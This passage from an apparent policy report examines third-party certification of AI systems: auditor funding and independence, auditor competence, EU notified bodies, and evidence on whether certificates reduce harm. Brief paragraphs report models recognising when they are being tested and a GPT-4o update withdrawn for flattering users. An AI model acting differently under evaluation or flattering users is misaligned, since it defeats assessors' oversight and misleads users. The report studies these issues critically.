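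The strongest argument for charging the certified firm is that nobody else will pay. Patients cannot realistically hire an auditor together, each hospital would prefer another hospital to pay, and a small state has little money. Charging the firm also seems fair, since it profits from the product. But the firm can pay without choosing the certifier, as some pre-shipment inspection programmes showed.

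Independent auditing costs more. The Gujarat scheme paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying, because the old price did not cover the work. The researchers raised the money specifically for the study, so the experiment does not show that a government would keep providing it every year.

### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend three protections for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

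Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulator-run funds, industry levies, businesses that use AI in regulated sectors, and insurers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. They do not choose between these payment models, because there is little evidence about how well the models work. Gujarat is one of the few places where anyone has tested one of them.

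Kalkar and colleagues propose replacing client payment entirely. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would hold the money and assign the work. Evaluators would submit a plan and a price, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick its own.

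The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It would also pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. These tests are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but evaluators would get no bonus for accuracy. Instead, those who did badly in quality reviews would get fewer assignments or lose their status.

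Several existing systems separate some of these roles.

| System | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees set under a 1992 law | Nobody; a public agency, the FDA, reviews the drug |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm |
| US audits of listed companies | The company under audit | The company |
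| Gujarat experiment | A central fund | The researchers, by lot |

Kalkar and colleagues also cite the American system for auditing listed companies as a model. Compulsory fees fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The system is therefore a precedent for funding an overseer, but a poor one for assigning evaluators. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

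Voluntary funds are easier to start, but they depend on the funder's continued goodwill. Meta, which owns Facebook, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust protects board members from dismissal by Meta, but the board can continue only if Meta keeps adding money.

Certifiers can face pressure even when the firm doesn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors of leading AI models need the developer's cooperation to see the next model, which gives them a reason to soften a harsh finding. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this makes evaluation on the company's terms seem normal, and report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.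 Paying evaluators from a fund would not solve this unless the law also guaranteed them access to the models.

The Illinois bill dealt with auditors' access to material, but each developer will still hire its own auditor. A company that dislikes a tough audit in 2028 can look for another firm in 2029.

### What a small state could impose from outside

A small state cannot in practice reassign the Munich certifier's clients or make an American developer pay into a fund, because a company that earned little there would stop selling rather than comply with such a law. Nor can it enforce the cooling-off rules, since they govern the careers of people who work elsewhere.

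The British model is more promising in sectors where a supervisor already licenses the buyer. A central bank could choose the reviewer of a foreign credit-scoring tool and require the local bank to pay. The bank would probably agree, but the AI supplier might refuse, and the review would then fail unless the bank's contract required the supplier to let the reviewer test the system. The supervisor would also have to find a reviewer with no commercial ties to the supplier, which may mean hiring from abroad.

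A government that formally recognises foreign certification schemes, as Dubai's financial centre has proposed to do, could require certifiers to be independent. For example, it could refuse certificates from a body whose sister company had advised the client. But if it required someone other than the client to choose the assessor, almost no schemes would qualify, because the client makes that choice under ISO/IEC 42001 and in most of the EU AI Act's third-party assessments.

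Disclosure is the easiest measure to demand, because it takes only a few questions in a purchasing form. The island hospital could ask the triage tool's seller:

- how it found the certifier, and who introduced them
- whether the certifier or a related company had also sold it advice or software
- whether it had changed certifiers in the past five years, and why
- whether any certifier or regulator had refused the product

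For a SOC 2 report, IANS suggests asking whether the auditors designed their own tests, how many clients they audit each year, and what business ties they have with the software company that prepared the evidence.

A dishonest seller could lie, and an honest one might not know everything about its certifier's other business. But a false written answer could give the hospital a claim under its contract with the seller, and the hospital would not have to persuade a court that the certifier owed it anything. The answers could also show the hospital where to look more closely. A seller that changed certifiers just before getting its certificate may have had a good reason, such as price, but the hospital could ask to see the first certifier's findings.

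## Do certifiers know enough to judge AI systems?

An independent certifier can still miss a dangerous fault in the triage tool if its staff do not understand the software, or if nobody has found a good way to test for it. Even a sound finding is of little use to the island hospital unless someone there can understand it and see what it leaves out.

### What an auditor must know

Certifiers were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024, but the first published standard for what their auditors must know about AI, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025. ISO (2025) sells it for 159 Swiss francs, but many of the requirements are free to read in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form from India's accreditation body, NABCB. On the form, a certifier seeking accreditation notes which of its documents covers each requirement, and NABCB's assessors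 mark each requirement yes or no.

| Role | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Auditor | University-level education or training; four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI; 24 hours of audit training; ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years |
| Leader of the audit team | All of the above, and an active part in every stage of three audits, supervised by someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
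| Person who reviews the audit report | The same as an auditor |
| Person who makes the final decision | More general knowledge is enough, if someone else reviewed the report |

During a transition period that runs into 2027, a team leader can count three information-security audits in place of the three AI audits otherwise required. Some current ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore be based on audits led by someone who had never taken part in an AI audit before.

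Each auditor must know the vocabulary, technology and risks of the client's industry. The team as a whole needs to understand machine learning, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed, though no single member has to know every area of AI.

Someone who spent four years in hospital IT support, including a year on software that sorts invoices, might well qualify to audit the triage tool's seller after taking the 24-hour course and joining three audits as a trainee. This auditor could tell whether the seller kept proper records of its tests, but it would probably take a doctor or a statistician to notice that the test patients were too healthy to represent those in an emergency department. The certifier can bring such an expert to advise the auditors, though the expert is not allowed to act as an auditor.

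The requirements suit their purpose, because experienced auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures without being able to build a neural network. But a buyer may mistake the result for a judgement on the product. To prevent this, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

The standard also limits how far a certifier can cut its price by cutting its hours. An annex sets out how to calculate the audit time, which the certifier may divide among its team but may not reduce. It must add time if it needs to check how the client corrected a failure. This should help with the problem in Gujarat, where factories paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. NABCB also requires certifiers to record how long each audit took and why, so a buyer could reasonably ask the seller how many days the audit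 took.

Some AI auditors work outside these rules. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists skills, quality and access to information among the market's main problems. *Going Pro?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considers whether AI assurance should become a profession. Accountants and doctors qualify by passing examinations on an established body of knowledge. An examination for AI auditors would need a similar body of knowledge, much of which does not yet exist.

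### How many certifiers there are

*A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (techpartner.news, September 2026) described an Australian certifier as "one of just four certification bodies globally" with accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The worldwide total must be higher, because ANAB in the United States had already accredited several certifiers, including Schellman and A-LIGN. Four may be the number on the list of JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, which accredited the Australian certifier.

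Each accreditation body keeps its own directory, and one certifier can appear in several, so counting certifiers would require combining the lists and removing duplicates. The total would also be a poor measure of capacity. The Australian firm operates in 17 countries and reports that its revenue is more than doubling each year. A certifier growing that fast has to compete with software companies to hire auditors with AI experience.

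The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that accreditation alone does not allow a certifier to assess systems under the EU AI Act, because only notified bodies may do so. The British certifier BSI has announced that it obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body in March 2026 to assess biometric AI. DEKRA, a German testing company accredited by the same body, calls itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Neither announcement shows that the company can already issue an EU certificate.

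An official anywhere can check. Under *Article 35*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies.

For medical AI, the list of bodies designated under the AI Act is likely to stay empty for some time. Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, said in 2026 that existing bodies might need a new designation under the Act, and that the procedure could start only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. The AI requirements reach medical devices in August 2028, which would leave about a year and a half for the bodies to be designated and to assess every product. Designation under the 2017 medical-device law was slow.

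Team-NB expects bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". It has an interest in saying so, because its members would like a lighter procedure. In October 2025 the association also asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs, according to RAPS. At the time, it complained that the Act requires them to employ specialists, and that very detailed qualification rules would force them to hire many more. But a hospital would be relying on those specialists. If the EU relaxes the qualifications to get more notified bodies in time, an island will receive its certificate sooner, but the people who issue it will have less expertise.

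Certifiers' expertise will also vary between products. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the assessment procedure determines which bodies may carry it out and what requirements they must meet. AI in a product is assessed under the law for that product, so a body known for checking lifts may assess the AI that controls a lift's doors.

### Why a pass is hard to define

Engineers can agree on the pressure a boiler must withstand, but they have no comparable standard for most AI systems. At the end of 2025, AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) listed the European framework of standards for assessing AI as still under development. The tests that researchers use also vary in quality. In 2025 Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. For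 the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was real or due to chance.

A tool can also perform well in its maker's tests and badly in a hospital. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic reported results between 0.76 and 0.83. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and got a result of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. Epic disputed the analysis and later revised the model.

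Tests of the software alone can miss what happens when people use it. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and other colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a chatbot. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used them named one in fewer than 35%, no better than the group without them. This was partly because users left out important details when they described the symptoms.

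There is still reason to test with real users, even though today's models are much stronger than the 2024 models used in the trial. The researchers also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures. A notified body that tests a triage tool with well-written cases could therefore pass one that does poorly when a frightened patient types six words.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 on the same scale as the sepsis model, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. An assessor can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, although recognising a test does not mean behaving differently in it.

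#### When the product changes

A system that has passed certification can stop meeting the standard after an update, without anyone noticing in time. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's automatic tests and its trial with a small share of users had both given good results. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

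If a triage tool had used that model, it might have become more likely to agree with a patient who described chest pain as "probably just indigestion". An assessor who had tested the tool in March would have had no reason to test it again in April. The seller would have had no reason to either, unless its monitoring happened to cover patients who play down their symptoms.

A narrow product is also harder to judge when it relies on a general-purpose model that the seller does not control. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to check that the seller's risk assessment covers outside services. The auditor can therefore confirm that the seller has considered the model's risks even if nobody has examined the model itself. A notified body could not solve this by asking the seller for access to the model, because the seller only rents it and cannot grant that access.

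#### What the client keeps back

The seller may also withhold material it does own. Before an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the seller tells the certifier whether it will withhold anything confidential, and NABCB's form gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit may not go ahead. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the judgement to a firm that will lose its fee if it says no. The buyer does not normally learn what was withheld.

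Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, argues in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that assessors may need independent, well-documented datasets for additional tests, as well as access to the manufacturer's own. Otherwise, they test the product only on data from patients the manufacturer chose. BSI sells algorithm and dataset testing separately from its audits for the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can have the certificate without the tests.

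These problems are smaller for a triage tool than for a general chatbot. A hospital eventually learns which patients had heart attacks, so an assessor with enough old records can count how many of them the tool would have made wait. The hard parts are getting the records and choosing the pass mark. A tool that misses fewer heart attacks will usually send more healthy people to the front of the queue. A large German hospital might accept that, but an island hospital with four emergency beds might fill them by noon with people who could have waited. The right balance depends on how many beds and doctors a hospital has, so a certifier cannot settle it from Munich.

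### What the relying state has to know

Even the EU has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, when it was about to gain the power to demand access to those models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for every 12 million EU residents.

Germany's bill to implement the AI Act puts the cost of specialist staff at one agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, at €3,678,000 a year. Spending the same amount per resident, an island of 90,000 people would have about €4,000 a year, which might pay one official for a month.

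Tiina Randma-Liiv and Külli Sarapuu, who study public administration in Estonia, describe officials in small states as generalists who cover work that a large ministry would divide among specialists. Such an official may deal with software licences, data protection and the hospital's ambulances in the same week. This can help, because one person may know both what a triage tool is for and who will use it, but it leaves little time to read a certificate closely.

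The AI Act may soon test this in Europe's smallest states. In June 2026 the Act was still being considered for inclusion in the agreement that extends the EU's market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The Act requires every member state to have at least one authority that vets notified bodies. If the rule carries over unchanged, Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, will need such an authority.

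A state that only accepts certificates needs to know much less than one that issues them, and some of what it needs to know has nothing to do with AI.

| Task | What it takes | Who on the island could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid and find its scope | An email to the certifier, which must normally answer | Any official |
| Obtain the audit report | The seller's consent, because the report is confidential | The purchasing officer, before signing the contract |
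| Notice that the version, setting or patients differ from those assessed | Knowledge of the hospital | An emergency nurse or doctor |
| Judge whether the seller's tests were any good | Statistics and experience with clinical studies | Perhaps nobody |

Reading the scope line on a certificate takes some practice. Suppose it reads "design and development of clinical decision-support software, Munich". That probably covers developing the triage tool, but it doesn't cover running the service, and the hospital will use the tool on servers that another part of the company operates in Dublin. An official who had seen ten such lines would probably notice the gap, but one who sees a certificate every two years, as is usual in a small state, probably would not.

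#### Patients the certifier never saw

The nurse's task in the table may be the most valuable, because AI systems often do worse with people unlike those in the original tests. In 2020 Allison Koenecke of Stanford University and colleagues played recordings of American speakers to speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the study shows that a single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between groups, even within one country and one language.

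The setting in which an AI system is used matters as much as the patients. Google tried a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand, a country with many diabetics and few eye specialists. In earlier tests the system had matched specialists, scoring above 90% on two standard measures of accuracy. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that in the clinics it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as ungradable. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms that were not dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, and one clinic screened about 100 patients instead of 200 on a day when its connection failed for two hours.

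None of this was a fault in the algorithm, and a laboratory test would not have found it. The nurses already knew how bright the rooms were and how often the connection failed. Thailand is not a small state, but a clinic on a small island could easily have the same lighting and a worse connection.

### Does the foreign certifier still know more?

Defenders of reliance reasonably reply that a ministry with no AI specialist knows even less than the certifier. Some of the certifier's teams may have only a year's experience with AI, its tests may be crude, and the seller may have withheld its source code. But the ministry's officials would not have interviewed the seller's engineers or sampled its release records, so even a weak certificate should leave them better informed than no certificate would.

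Some questions about the seller of an AI system have the same answer for every hospital, such as whether it reviews its code before release, protects patient records and investigates complaints. A foreign auditor who has spent several days at the seller's office can answer these questions far better than an official in a small state.

A foreign certifier's judgment is weaker when the answer depends on local conditions. Neither the certifier nor the ministry knows how the triage tool ranks a diabetic patient who describes chest pain in Creole. The hospital's emergency nurses are better placed to check. They could learn something useful in an afternoon by entering fifty old cases, with the names removed, and comparing the tool's rankings with what happened to the patients. Fifty cases are too few to measure a rare error, but enough to reveal that a tool regularly misunderstands local speech.

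The reply also depends on the certificate adding to whatever the hospital would have done without it. If the nurses would have tried the fifty cases, but skipped them because the purchasing officer said Europe had already approved the tool, the island has less information about the tool than it would have had without the certificate.

The reply does hold for Estonia's identity cards. The laboratories missed the flaw in the chip, but a ministry inspecting it alone would probably have missed it too, so relying on the laboratories did not weaken the cards.

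## Are certified firms and products safer?

The purchasing officer at the island hospital cannot tell how good a certifier's auditors are, or whether the fee influenced them. That would matter less if certified products caused less harm, on average, than uncertified ones. To find out, a researcher needs a record of harm, such as injuries, hacked computers or missed heart attacks, and a similar group of firms or products without the certificate. The researcher must also work out whether certification made firms safer or attracted firms that were already careful.

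If careful sellers are the ones that apply, a certificate helps the hospital find a careful seller even if the audit changed nothing. But a government considering making certificates compulsory should care whether the audit itself makes sellers more careful, because once every seller has a certificate, it no longer identifies the careful ones.

### What a buyer can learn from a pass

In this invented example, 100 triage tools are on sale, 10 of them are unsafe, and a certifier examines them all. It passes 95% of the safe tools. The buyer's risk then depends on how many of the unsafe tools it also passes.

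| Certifier | Unsafe tools passed | Safe tools passed | Unsafe share of certified tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 9.5 of 10 | 85.5 of 90 | 10% |
| Lenient | 6 of 10 | 85.5 of 90 | 6.6% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 85.5 of 90 | 2.3% |

The fractions are averages. If a share u of the tools is unsafe and the certifier passes a share m of those, the unsafe share of certified tools is:

u × m / (u × m + (1 − u) × 0.95)

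A buyer who picks a certified tool at random has about a 1 in 15 chance of getting an unsafe one if the certifier is lenient, and 1 in 44 if it is strict. Without certificates the chance would be 1 in 10, so even the lenient certifier reduces the risk. But the two certificates would look the same, so the buyer would not know which risk applied.

The difference grows when an institution buys a lot of software. If a hospital bought ten systems from markets like this one, its chance of owning at least one unsafe system would be about 49% with the lenient certifier, about 21% with the strict one, and 65% with no certificates.

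A buyer would learn more from a refusal than from a pass, but sellers do not advertise refusals. The lenient certifier refuses 8.5 tools on average, and 4 of those are unsafe.

The safety of certified products also depends on who applies. If sellers of weak products are more eager to get a certificate, so that 30 of the 100 applicants are unsafe, even the strict certifier's list is 8.3% unsafe, which is worse than the lenient certifier's list in the table. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of applicants are unsafe as well as how strict the auditors are, and for most real certificates nobody has published either figure.

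### Certificates for workplace safety

Workplace injuries are a good source of evidence because many employers must report them whether or not they are certified. OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, was a standard for managing workplace safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to follow certain procedures but not to reach a set level of performance.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

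Safer workplaces were also more likely to adopt the standard. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on workplace safety, discussed a draft of the study in the LRQA podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications. Each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of a workplace adopting the standard within two years, or 36% lower odds if the case was serious enough to cause lost working time. A buyer who preferred certified suppliers would therefore have found safer ones for both reasons.

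LRQA is itself a certifier, but Cottam acknowledged the limits. The estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise, and the data covered only the United States. Two smaller Spanish studies had found the opposite pattern, with worse accident records among the firms that sought certification. Matching also cannot account for factors the researchers did not observe. For example, an employer that hires a good safety manager may both have fewer injuries and apply for a certificate.

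Certificates seem to help less with hazards outside their subject. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which adopted the quality-management standard ISO 9001. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. The hospital should be similarly cautious about the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in its folder. The certified company may be well run, but the standard covers information security, not patient safety.

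#### Two Canadian provinces

Canada has its own workplace safety certificate, the Certificate of Recognition (COR). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) covers Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) covers Ontario. Both compare certified firms with similar uncertified ones before and after certification.

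| Change in certified firms, relative to similar firms | Alberta, 2000–2015 | Ontario, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified firms in the study | 14,377 | 346 |
| Injuries that kept someone off work | 14% lower | 28% lower |
| Those injuries plus ones that led to lighter duties | 3% lower | Not reported |
| Injuries with no time off work | Not reported | No change |

The rows differ so much partly because an employer can reduce time off work without preventing an accident. If a roofer with a broken wrist comes in the next day to answer the phone, the injury does not count as lost time. In an earlier report on the Alberta data, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (2018), McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues suspected that this explained some of the improvement. Certified firms in Alberta can get up to 20% off their insurance premiums if they bring claim costs below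 a target, which gives them a reason both to prevent injuries and to move injured workers to desk work.

In Alberta, the certificate had no measurable benefit in oil and gas or forestry, and little or no effect in firms with up to ten employees, which could use a simpler audit. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found no benefit in small firms or outside construction, and warned that even the construction result might reflect which firms chose to apply.

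Among Alberta's larger firms, those with lower audit scores had more injuries. Small firms had simpler audits, which gave most of them scores close to 100%, and these scores did not predict injuries at all. Scores that are nearly all the same cannot separate safe firms from unsafe ones. A buyer usually sees only that a company passed, so even a score that predicted injuries would not reach buyers in a small state.

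#### Korea and Mexico

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared matched certified and uncertified Korean workplaces from a 2021 survey. The certified workplaces had internal arrangements more favourable to safety, but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. The data came from a single year, so the study could not show whether the certified workplaces had started out worse and improved.

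Hospitals are a closer comparison for the triage tool. In health care, "accreditation" usually means that an outside body has assessed the hospital itself. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none found harm overall. The comparative studies that linked accreditation to fewer deaths all came from two schemes, one American and one Danish.

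Mexico's scheme did worse. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital rose after accreditation. One possible reason is that accredited hospitals took in sicker patients, but that explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks rose too. A government that adopted accreditation because it worked in Denmark could easily get results like Mexico's instead.

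### Security certificates

The British government's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. At the basic level, a company answers questions about its own systems and an assessor reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests. Both certificates last one year.

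*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an official blog post by Anne W from 2024, reports that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80%. Feryal Clark, then the minister responsible for cybersecurity, told an anniversary event that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*).

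That claim is too strong. The insurer compared certified and uncertified holders of the same policy, which is better than having no comparison group, but the certificates were not randomly assigned. Just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible British organisations held one in early 2024, according to The Record, and those organisations were probably more careful than others to begin with. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) also notes that most users thought they would have adopted the protections anyway.

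The insurance policy may explain part of the gap. Certified organisations that qualify get it free, but it covers only £25,000, and some already have a larger policy that they would presumably claim on first. Uncertified organisations have to buy their cover and may do so because they expect to need it. The certificate could still prevent many attacks, but 92% is far above the effect that researchers have found for any workplace-safety certificate. Anne W gives neither the number of claims nor any adjustment for these differences.

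Clark also said that organisations that require suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation that the government published the same day, only 8% of users had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge. Certified users and organisations that had never been certified were both confident in their defences. Pye Tait Consulting took this as a sign of overconfidence, so the survey is a poor guide to which organisations are secure.

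In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University checked whether the five protections would mitigate 200 known vulnerabilities. Pye Tait Consulting reports that they mitigated 99%, while a later team counts only 131 of the 200 as mitigated. The higher figure probably includes partial mitigation.

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's files. They drew each breach as a tree of events and marked where a protection would have interrupted it. The five Cyber Essentials protections could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often needed other measures, such as backups, staff training and monitoring.

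This is good evidence that the protections work, but it does not show that certified firms have them in place. At the basic level, the assessor relies largely on the company's answers. Badva and colleagues studied only organisations that attackers had already breached, so their results cannot show how often certified firms avoid being breached.

#### ISO/IEC 27001

The evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security certificate in the hospital's folder, is much thinner. In the Cyber Essentials survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had this certificate but not the British one said they had only some of the five basic protections. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but a company can evidently pass an audit of its security management without having all five.

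Companies that earn money from certification make bolder claims, as in the title of PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. By PECB's own figures, fewer than 24,000 companies worldwide had the certificate in 2014, so a short list of breached companies could easily include none of them even if the certificate made no difference. To show an effect, PECB would have had to compare breach rates between certified and uncertified companies of similar size and business.

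Pandey, in a student thesis, compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and found that access control, operations security and supplier relations mattered most. Because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the study cannot show whether certified organisations are breached less often. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) reports that share prices fell relative to expectations when companies obtained the certificate. Investors may have disliked the cost or suspected a hidden problem, but their reaction does not measure security.

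Security certificates for products have a slightly better record. The *sec-certs* project found fewer and less severe vulnerabilities in products that met certain requirements.

### When the wrong firms apply

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American company that certified their privacy practices. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School checked more than 500,000 popular websites against SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

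Visitors would have been safer avoiding sites with the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman attributes this to which sites applied. A well-known shop does not need a seal, but a site that visitors have reason to distrust has a lot to gain from one. If the certifier does little checking, dubious sites become concentrated among those it certifies. Sites with the seal were still less safe when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the difference was not just due to shops being riskier than hobby pages.

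A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to have some value, so the problem was TRUSTe's checking rather than web seals in general.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every successful site had to make changes first. But a refusal rate means little unless we know who applied. If many applicants are bad, a certifier can refuse 12% of them and still certify firms that are worse on average than the market as a whole, as the invented example shows.

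A better defence is that the two tests measured different things. TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal information, and a site could follow its privacy policy while offering a harmful download. Visitors, though, were unlikely to read the seal so narrowly. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 yearly rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

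AI certification could attract either safer or riskier firms. A careful developer may seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it already has most of the procedures. But an unknown seller may seek one to avoid awkward questions from buyers, and the promise that clients can skip their own reviews appeals most to a seller who fears them.

### What is known about AI

Radiology has more certified AI products than almost any other field. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 products with a CE mark and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had a study of anything beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether doctors made different decisions or patients did better.

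AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* describes how Noa Antonissen, van Leeuwen and others repeated the search for 173 products on sale in 2023. The share of products with published evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy from 18% to 31%. However, the share of studies independent of the seller had fallen from 49% to 45%.

A product without a published study may still be safe, since the notified body may have seen data that the maker kept private. The searches show how much evidence a buyer can check, not how many patients a product harms. They also have no comparison group, because a product of this kind needs a CE mark before anyone can sell it in the EU. The *BMJ* study of heart and bone devices avoided this problem by comparing European with American approval, and found more alerts and recalls among devices approved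 first in Europe.

Antonissen and colleagues returned to the subject in May 2026 with a review of CE-marked software that looks for lung nodules on scans. Most products could detect and measure standard nodules, but there was little support for harder cases, such as nodules inside an airway or with a cyst, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*. The reviewers advise caution and monitoring after installation. A hospital that read only the certificate might not expect this weakness.

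#### New York's bias audits

New York City has required independent audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that, under Local Law 144, an employer using such a tool must have it audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

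A 2024 study by Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision and lets employers judge whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing result could therefore decide that the law did not apply to it. The published audits probably come from employers with better results, so they are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

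The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

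The department had the most trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's press release on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. A city of more than eight million people could not tell who was breaking the law, even with a department assigned to the task. The audits therefore do not show whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly than unaudited ones.

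#### ISO/IEC 42001

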